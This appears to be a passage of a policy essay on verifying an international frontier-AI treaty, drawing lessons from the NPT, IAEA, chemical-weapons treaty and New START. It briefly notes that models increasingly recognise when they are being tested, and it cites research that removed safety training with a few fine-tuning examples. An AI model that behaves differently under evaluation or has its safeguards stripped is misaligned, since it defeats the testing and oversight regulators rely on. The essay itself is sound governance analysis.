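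The agency would also need staff who understand the technology, and they could be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, who studied verification in 33 arms control treaties for *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, note that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They recommend continuous remote monitoring for AI, with visits when something looks wrong. If the technology for this is missing and the agency relies on physical access instead, it would need more inspectors, which would make the hiring problem worse.

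### Published and stolen models

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have spread, and a theft may leave no public trace, so the agency would have to check how well developers protect their weights before any are stolen.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that building closely. Inspectors could also watch the traffic that leaves it. If the weights were a trillion numbers of one byte each, and the outgoing connection carried at most one megabyte a second, a thief would need nearly 12 days to send a complete copy. Customers could still receive text, which takes up very little space.

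Parts of this are possible now, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says companies' security is unlikely to withstand a well-equipped state. Checking that security is also delicate, because a list of weaknesses would be valuable to a rival's spies. A government might let a national regulator see such a list but not an international inspector.

A treaty could also require chips to run only approved models, so that a stolen copy would be less useful. The closest precedent is copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record. The rule would cover only chips the agency already monitored. If a treaty banned publishing dangerous models, the agency could therefore expect to catch known companies that did so, but it could not verify that nobody possesses such a model.

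### Research

Research can be done with very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. According to the paper, no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret team would eventually need equipment that is easier to find.

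The paper lists 28 possible methods. For finding secret projects, it favours whistleblowers and intelligence work, both of which are available now. The American securities regulator is a possible model for rewarding whistleblowers. It gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At known companies, AI systems could search code for forbidden methods and report only suspected breaches. The companies could also host full-time inspectors, as American nuclear plants have since 1978. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for a voluntary version, in which outside evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams.

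The agency could also examine the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might still discover a new method, but it could not easily use it on a monitored cluster.

Several of these measures would invade people's privacy. Under *Article IX* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the agency could track researchers' jobs and whereabouts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression. These measures would also become less effective if AI systems took over the research, because a secret project would then need few people who could reveal it.

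### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

A fixed threshold loosens as methods improve. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a model that first took C₀ FLOP to train will take

C = C₀ / gʸ

after y years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g is about six. The paper combines results for 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, so it can compare old and new models that did not take the same tests. One number cannot describe everything a model can do, and the estimate is higher than earlier ones, including the threefold rate MIRI used for its draft.

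If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of six each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP when a treaty is signed will take about 2.8 × 10²³ two years later. A cluster of 100 H100s, small enough to fit in a container, could train it in about a month. If the compute falls by a factor of three each year, the cluster would need about four months. Either way, training would have moved from a site that inspectors can usually find with satellites to one that they cannot. The change may be slower, because some of the most important improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

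Training computation is already a poor guide to which models are the most advanced. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) revealed in December that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. President Biden's reporting rule applied only above 10²⁶ operations, so it would have missed these models. At half their top speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in under four months. A pseudonymous forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), called the figure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Someone replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

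The news is bad, but anyone with 10,000 chips would also need Anthropic's methods to produce a leading model, and those took Anthropic more than one training run to discover. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. An agency that monitored the large clusters could therefore still slow the search for better methods, even if the final training run no longer needed such a cluster.

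### Keeping the limits effective

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise it regularly and lower it whenever a model matched an earlier one with less computation. The European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the panel would have to divide the limit by six each year to hold capabilities steady. The rule would stay relevant but might not be enforceable. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as thresholds fall, searching for hidden sites fails before tracking new chips or monitoring known ones does. A lower limit would also subject more universities and ordinary companies to inspection.

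A treaty could instead limit what models can do, and use tests to check whether they exceed the limit. This is closer to what governments care about, but the results come late, and inspectors cannot test a model they don't know about. Tests also cannot yet establish the most a model could do, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Test results would still be useful as an alarm, because inspectors would know something was wrong if models kept improving quickly under a treaty that was supposed to stop them.

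Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Developers already track this loss and use it to forecast how capable a model will be. Kaplan welcomes the discussion but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, in which developers teach the model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become more dangerous while its loss stayed the same.

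Limits on research would target the progress that weakens thresholds. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 per cent would reduce a sixfold yearly gain to about 20 per cent a year (6⁰·¹ ≈ 1.2). A threshold would then weaken as much in ten years as it now does in one. Both the guess and the assumption of proportional slowing are very uncertain, and AI systems that could do research in secret would undermine them. This approach would also make a limit on large training runs, the easiest rule to verify, depend on limits on research, which are among the hardest.

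*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap that would be easier to check. Companies could spend no more than 15 per cent of their computing power on research that makes AI more capable. They would disclose how they divide that power, and independent auditors would verify the figures. The companies would have to agree on what counts as such research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a definition broad enough to restrict some harmless work, in order to keep companies from relabelling dangerous work. Auditors could apply the cap in data centres they already monitored, without finding every small experiment elsewhere. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI-driven progress by about a year, which they would use to negotiate a more durable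 arrangement.

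## Which lessons of the nuclear treaties apply to AI?

Besides inspection, an AI treaty could borrow from how the NPT's negotiators persuaded countries to give up a weapon that five others would keep, and from the treaty's rules on how a party can leave. Many critics think AI differs too much from nuclear technology for this history to help. Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. But there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can be sure which of its policies worked.

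### Objections to the comparison

Governments do not agree about the dangers of AI the way they agreed about the dangers of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Belfield replies that the leading states already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security. But a government that fears misuse by others has little reason to accept a ban on its own work. Belfield also hoped that tests would narrow the disagreement, but they have not settled it.

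Even agreement about the danger would not be enough. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both knew what an atomic bomb could do, and the Baruch Plan still failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. If this is right, an AI treaty needs rivals who each expect to gain from restraint.

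Another difference is that private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments built the first bombs. The nuclear approach can still work if a treaty obliges governments to regulate their companies and each party passes laws that let inspectors in. International inspectors already visit privately owned chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Belfield adds that a frontier AI regime could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. But companies can lobby against inspection. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and that treaty still has no inspectors.

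The objection that AI has countless uses is more serious. Uranium also has both peaceful and military uses, but inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched it. The reactor at Bushehr in Iran uses uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026), while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. Even this distinction is less clear than the percentages suggest, since reaching 4.5 per cent takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90. There is no equivalent measurement for AI. The same model might help a vaccine researcher and a poisoner, and its training would look the same in either case.

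The NPT's distinction between peaceful and military use fails for general-purpose models, because the same model can perform both kinds of task. An AI treaty would have to limit something else, such as training computation. Hatz describes Hickey's proposal to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, which draws on experience with the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles. Nobody yet knows how to do this for general-purpose models.

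AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. Nine years passed between the Irish resolution of 1961 and the NPT's entry into force. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year for nine years, the computation needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of ten million. The trend may well not last that long, but a threshold negotiators chose at the start of such talks would be useless by the end.

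Governments can move faster when the leading powers want an agreement. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It entered into force that October. They had years of earlier talks to build on, and they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. AI negotiators could similarly begin with large training runs and leave research for later, accepting a known gap. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that the shock of the atomic bomb briefly made radical proposals respectable. A crisis might do the same for AI, which is a good reason to draft treaties and test inspection methods beforehand.

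### Why a transfer ban cannot recall a published model

Article I of the NPT forbids the recognised nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone. A bomb or a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place at a time. If a supplier hands it over, the supplier has less, and the recipient has to store it and could in principle give it back.

None of this is true of a published AI model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, which consist of 671 billion numbers. At one byte per number, someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download them in about an hour and a half. If governments later banned the transfer of R1, DeepSeek could delete its files and Hugging Face could remove its copies, but the copies people had already downloaded would still work, and their owners could make more without DeepSeek's help.

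Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor them. Safety training offers little protection once the weights are public. In experiments that Gomes cites, researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The attack also worked on Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. OpenAI can block a customer who does this, but Meta cannot change the copies of Llama 2 that other people hold.

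Nuclear secrets have spread irreversibly too. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and gave Libya a bomb design. But Libya lacked the material for a bomb, and it gave up its programme in 2003. A bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can skip training, the most expensive step, and run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

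Belfield answers the objection that software is intangible by proposing to monitor training. This works only if someone recognises the danger before the developer publishes the model. If users discover a dangerous ability six months later, a transfer ban comes too late. The ban would therefore have to change for AI, so that developers had to protect the weights from theft and pass tests before publishing them. A published model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous even after better models appear.

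### The NPT's unequal bargain

A ban on publishing models would have drawbacks, especially for poorer countries. Gomes argues that many countries cannot train their own models but can download other people's and adapt them to local needs. If a treaty took this option away, those countries would want something in return, as countries without nuclear weapons did in the 1960s.

The NPT recognises as nuclear powers only the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. The same five hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and gets two promises in return. Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all parties to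 negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

Both promises are vague. Article IV does not specify how much help a country should receive, or whether its right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enriching uranium. Iran and the United States have argued over that question for decades. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, but all five powers still have them. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

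The inequality has not stopped most countries from joining, though India gives it as a reason for staying out. In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent, so countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it expire. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

### What could leading AI states offer?

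Leading states could offer access to their models over the internet, which would be safer than much nuclear assistance. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, whereas an AI company that hosts its own model keeps the weights and can cut off a user. But the power to cut off users also makes the offer weak, because a country could build its hospitals and schools around a service and then lose it in a political dispute. Gomes also warns that such services send national data to foreign companies.

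Ordinary models may soon be too cheap for governments to use in bargaining. Gomes cites a 280-fold fall in the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 between November 2022 and October 2024. Governments would probably have to offer their best models or guarantee access for many years.

Chips would give countries more independence by letting them run models and keep their data at home. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on Eisenhower's proposal for sharing nuclear technology. Its members would regulate frontier AI domestically, share the benefits widely, and together keep essential inputs from countries that stayed out. But a large shipment of chips, like a reactor, has both permitted and forbidden uses, so the offer would have to come with monitoring.

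Sharing money doesn't directly spread dangerous abilities, and a treaty can state the exact amount. Belfield reports that a French government commission proposed a €500 million international fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to finance computing in developing countries. At 2025 prices, €500 million would buy fewer than 20,000 H100 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. A serious offer would need to be much larger, and the countries where AI companies earn their profits would have to agree to share them. A halt to AI development would also leave less new revenue to share.

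The counterpart to Article VI would be a promise by the leading states to limit their own AI development. Negotiators could improve on the nuclear version by setting a date and a measurable limit, such as a cap on training computation. Countries without large AI companies could then see whether the leading states were keeping their promise.

### Would a ban on everyone avoid the grievance?

Belfield expects critics to call the Secure Chips Agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, and names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as importers that might resent it. The agreement would be fairer than an embargo, but importers might compare it with buying chips freely. It has a clear advantage over the NPT, because a country could qualify by changing its regulations, while the NPT limits nuclear-weapon status to countries that tested a bomb before 1967.

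Banning every state from building superintelligence would avoid the NPT's formal inequality, but practical inequalities would remain. The United States and China would keep their AI companies and existing models, and MIRI's November draft gives only those two countries votes on its Council. If the ban ended, they would probably restart well ahead of everyone else. Other countries would also give up medicines and economic growth that better AI might have brought. They would have less to resent than under the NPT, but they could still reasonably ask for a vote and a share in the benefits of existing AI.

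### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's parties normally meet every five years to review the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), this year's four-week conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the eight-page draft to the delegates for adoption, because there was clearly no consensus.

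One important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Association that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. At earlier review conferences, Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them.

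Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", but it has no direct legal effect. The NPT remains in force, and inspections continue under the existing agreements. Delegates expressed general support for the treaty, but *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

The NPT can survive such a deadlock because its basic prohibition does not need frequent revision. An AI treaty's compute threshold might need revision every year, and it would soon be obsolete if any party could block a change. The NPT parties' practice of deciding by consensus is therefore a poor model for an AI treaty, which would need either majority votes on the threshold or a formula that lowers it automatically.

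### Leaving the treaty

Under Article X, a party may leave the NPT if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". It must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council three months in advance. The treaty gives nobody the power to reject the explanation.

North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites, because samples suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused, and gave notice of withdrawal in March. It suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

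That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, on 10 January 2003, announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

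A country that leaves the NPT also ends its comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lasts only while the country is a party to the treaty. Inspectors therefore lose their access just when other governments most need information. Article X does not require the departing country to dismantle anything it built while it was a party.

These withdrawal rules would be much more dangerous for AI. A country with a monitored cluster of 100,000 H100s could give three months' notice and obey the treaty until the last day. Running at half their top speed, the chips would then pass 10²⁶ FLOP within 12 days of the country's exit. North Korea took three years and nine months to get from withdrawal to a nuclear test, even though it already had plutonium. With AI, other governments would get almost all their warning from the notice period.

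If the country instead started training on the day it gave notice, it could perform almost 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the three months, about 39 times the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4. Inspectors would probably notice, but other governments would have to act within days.

A longer notice period would help only if the country also lost the means to train the model. MIRI's exit rules are meant to ensure this, but a government could ignore them. Belfield's idea of chips that need regular permits would be harder to defy. A treaty could also keep inspectors' rights in force for several years after a country leaves. An AI treaty probably needs some version of Article X, since few governments would accept a treaty they could never leave, but allowing exit on three months' notice with no conditions would be a serious mistake.

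### Iran and the Security Council veto

The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993 and again in 2003, but the Council imposed broad sanctions only after the country's 2006 nuclear test. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

When governments also use force, a country can stop cooperating with inspectors, as Iran did in 2025. That June, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for not cooperating with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attack. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA later that month, citing the agency's failure to condemn the strikes. The United States and Israel attacked again in February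 2026.

On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (ABC News, 2026) describes new sanctions as unlikely, because Russia and China are allies of Iran and have vetoes. By mid-November, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

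The IAEA's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was 440.9 kg. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not been able to verify the figure since the strikes. The stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity, so the stock could be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Associated Press reports that the IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed just before the war.

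Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling and say inspectors could return at any time. PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that some members of parliament want to leave the NPT. Iran was still a party to the treaty in November.

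The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but the IAEA lost track of the uranium. A strike on a data centre could have a worse result, because someone might already have copied the model's weights to another country. The threat of strikes could also make governments less willing to tell inspectors the truth. A government that feared an unjustified attack might see the register of chip clusters in MIRI's plan as a list of targets.

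Relying on the Security Council would be a bigger problem for AI than it is for nuclear weapons, because the two leading AI powers both have vetoes. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers one way around a veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China reject their validity.

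An AI treaty could use the same mechanism by stopping chip exports to a country found to be non-compliant unless members voted to continue them. This would work mainly against countries that depend on imported chips.

### Has the NPT slowed the spread of nuclear weapons?

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do: the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs but dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

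Six countries acquired nuclear weapons in the 25 years before the NPT took effect, counting Israel, which most experts believe had them by the late 1960s. Only four more have done so in the 56 years since. The average rate fell from about one new nuclear state every four years to about one every fourteen.

The treaty may not deserve all the credit. Kennedy may have overestimated the danger he described. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead, and others found the cost too high. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons work. Export controls also made it harder to buy the necessary equipment.

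Comparing parties with non-parties is also hard because countries choose whether to join. If 90 countries that do not want a bomb join the treaty and ten that want one stay out, no party will build a bomb, even though the treaty has changed nobody's plans. In a 2016 study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how willing each country was to join treaties in general. They still found that NPT parties were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is evidence that the treaty works, but no statistical correction can fully account for a government's private intentions.

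The treaty and outside pressure also worked together. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 under American pressure, accepting a legal duty not to acquire nuclear weapons and inspections to check that it complied. Iraq, Libya and North Korea still ran secret weapons programmes while they were parties to the treaty, and the IAEA and Western governments say that Iran did so until 2003. Of these four, only North Korea is known to have built a bomb.

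The NPT probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though nobody can say by how much. This is encouraging for a chip agreement, which would also restrict scarce equipment that most countries have to import. The NPT's record is weaker evidence for controls on model weights, which are much easier to copy and hide than uranium. It offers almost no support for the idea that a treaty can make the leading powers stop, since the five recognised nuclear states joined the NPT without giving up their weapons.

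## Should the treaty and the agency be one instrument or two?

Governments have tried several arrangements besides the NPT and the IAEA. The treaty banning chemical weapons created its own inspectors, while the treaty banning biological weapons has none. The treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force, yet an agency set up in 1996 monitors the world for explosions. Under New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, the United States and Russia inspected each other.

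| Treaty | First signed | In force | Members | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Since 1975 | Almost 190 parties | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Since 1997 | 193 parties | An agency that the treaty created |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | No | More than 175 ratifications | A provisional agency |
| New START | 2010 | 2011 to 2026 | United States and Russia | Each party inspected the other |

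### Chemical and biological weapons

In the 1960s, diplomats in Geneva discussed chemical and biological weapons together. A chemical ban looked especially hard to check because ordinary factories use many of the ingredients of chemical weapons, so in 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. The resulting treaty does not provide for inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

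The Soviet Union helped write the biological treaty and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

Governments later tried to add inspections. They began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995 and had a draft of about 200 pages by 2001. That July the United States rejected it, arguing that the inspections would miss a determined cheat while exposing American defence and business secrets. The talks collapsed, and no later attempt has produced an inspectorate.

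The chemical negotiators insisted on inspections, and their treaty opened for signature 21 years after the biological one. During that delay, in the 1980s, Iraq built and used chemical weapons, and no inspector had a right to look for them. Now any country that joins the chemical treaty also joins the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and must admit its inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that parties declared 97 factories for making chemical weapons and that most are verifiably gone. By July 2023 inspectors had also confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that parties had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

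Any party to the chemical treaty can demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Scher and colleagues modelled their short-notice inspections on this procedure, but required the United States and China to both agree before an inspection can start. Inspections under the chemical treaty are much harder to block, but the procedure is untested because no party demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century.

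Putting the ban and the inspectors in one treaty does not guarantee compliance. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators blamed its air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the other parties suspended its voting rights. Still, the investigators had the authority to gather evidence and name a culprit, which nobody had after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

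The chemical treaty covers ingredients as well as finished weapons, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this a strong analogy for controlling AI chips.

### The test ban and New START

The test-ban treaty creates an agency, but neither the ban nor the agency takes full legal effect until 44 named states have ratified the treaty. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

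In November 1996, the signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty passed a resolution setting up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. The commission now runs about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories. The stations pick up vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site, because that right begins only when the treaty is in force.

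An AI agency in the same position could probably study satellite images and keep a voluntary register of chips, but it might have no right to enter a data centre. The test ban also shows that when one treaty sets out the ban and creates the inspectorate, a state whose ratification is required for entry into force can hold up both. The signatories got round this only by basing the commission on a separate resolution.

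New START had no agency. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The other eight were at sites with only non-deployed equipment. A joint commission handled disputes.

This suited two rivals with large intelligence services, since neither had to trust an international official with its secrets. But the checks depended entirely on relations between the two governments. They paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. In February 2023 it suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, and the United States began withholding its own data. NTI's *The End of New START* reports that American officials saw no sign that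 Russia had broken out of the limits, but could no longer confirm that it was complying with the warhead limit.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had not answered a Russian offer to observe its limits for another year. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that the two countries were not discussing a replacement. There was no surviving inspectorate that a future treaty could use. An agency might have kept its staff and methods after the treaty expired, but it could not have forced Russia to open its bases, a limit the IAEA has also faced in Iran.

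### The case for two instruments

A separate agency can start work before governments agree on a ban. The IAEA was inspecting reactors years before the NPT existed. According to Gomes, Robinson proposed a similar plan for AI in 2025, in which the United States and China would begin negotiating at once and establish an initial agency through the United Nations by 2028. Starting early matters because the number of AI chips keeps growing, and inspectors may later have to search for any chip sold without a record.

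The agency could also admit governments that refuse the treaty's ban, as the IAEA admitted India, Israel and Pakistan. These governments would help pay for the agency, send it experts, and perhaps let it inspect some of their sites.

One agency can serve several treaties. In 1967, a year before the NPT opened for signature, Latin American governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of their region and gave the IAEA the job of checking compliance. The IAEA does the same for similar treaties covering the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia, and it monitored the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. An AI agency could likewise check a training limit between the United States and China, a chip agreement like Belfield's, and whatever rules governments later adopt on publishing model weights. Qualified inspectors will be scarce and expensive, so hiring a new set for each treaty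 would be wasteful.

Separate instruments can also outlive one another. The Soviet Union declared that an American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would justify leaving START, the 1991 treaty that cut both sides' long-range nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association points out that when the United States did leave the missile treaty in 2002, Russia stayed in START and negotiated a further agreement. If one treaty had contained both sets of limits, the American exit would have ended them all.

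This advantage has a limit. If the NPT collapsed, the IAEA would keep its staff and laboratories but lose much of its access, because most of its inspection agreements would end too.

### The case for one instrument

A single instrument can bring a rule and its verification into force on the same day. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 illustrates the risk of settling them separately. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for numerical limits. But American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance, and the treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after the two governments had negotiated a new verification protocol. An AI training limit that nobody could measure might be delayed as long, and AI would have advanced in the meantime.

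A single text also stops governments from accepting only the half they like. If the two were separate, a country might join the AI agency for technical help and influence over standards but refuse the ban. India has long sat on the IAEA's Board without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues would reserve large AI clusters for countries that accept the whole agreement, which would give governments a strong reason to accept the ban.

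The agency's membership matters even more if the agency will help decide when a ban ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at eight arms-control and environmental arrangements, including the NPT and the ozone treaties, and found that none states the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. It recommends that an AI agreement create an organisation at the outset. After a fixed period, the organisation would specify when AI development could safely resume. If that job went to a separate agency with a wider membership, governments that had never accepted the ban would have a say in lifting it.

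Combining the treaty and the agency in one instrument can also drive governments away. A country that would accept inspectors but not a halt to AI development has to refuse both, and the agency then learns nothing about its data centres. The absence of a small chip importer would do little harm, but the absence of a country with its own chip factories could defeat the purpose of the agency.

### India's nuclear test of 1974

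The remaining argument for a single instrument is that an agency should not promote a technology before governments have agreed on limits. Supporters can cite India as an example.

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not yet exist, and the agreement did not give outside inspectors the right to check. The reactor started up in 1960. Four years later India finished a plant that could extract plutonium from the used fuel with a chemical process that American scientists had made public. Many of India's nuclear scientists had trained in the United States.

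India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. That description was more plausible then than it sounds today, because American and Soviet engineers had tested nuclear blasts for digging canals and releasing natural gas, and the IAEA held expert meetings on such uses in the 1970s. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would regard any explosion as a breach of India's promise of peaceful use. Canada stopped its nuclear assistance after the test, but India already had the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the expertise.

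The order of events supports the argument, since governments spread the technology in the 1950s and agreed on a general ban only in 1968, when India had everything it needed and could stay out. But the problem arose because two governments promoted nuclear technology without insisting on inspection, not because the IAEA was founded early; the agency did not supply India's reactor. A single instrument in 1956 might not have helped either, since India was already a leading critic of strict safeguards and would probably have refused to sign. The outcome would then have depended on whether Canada still supplied the reactor.

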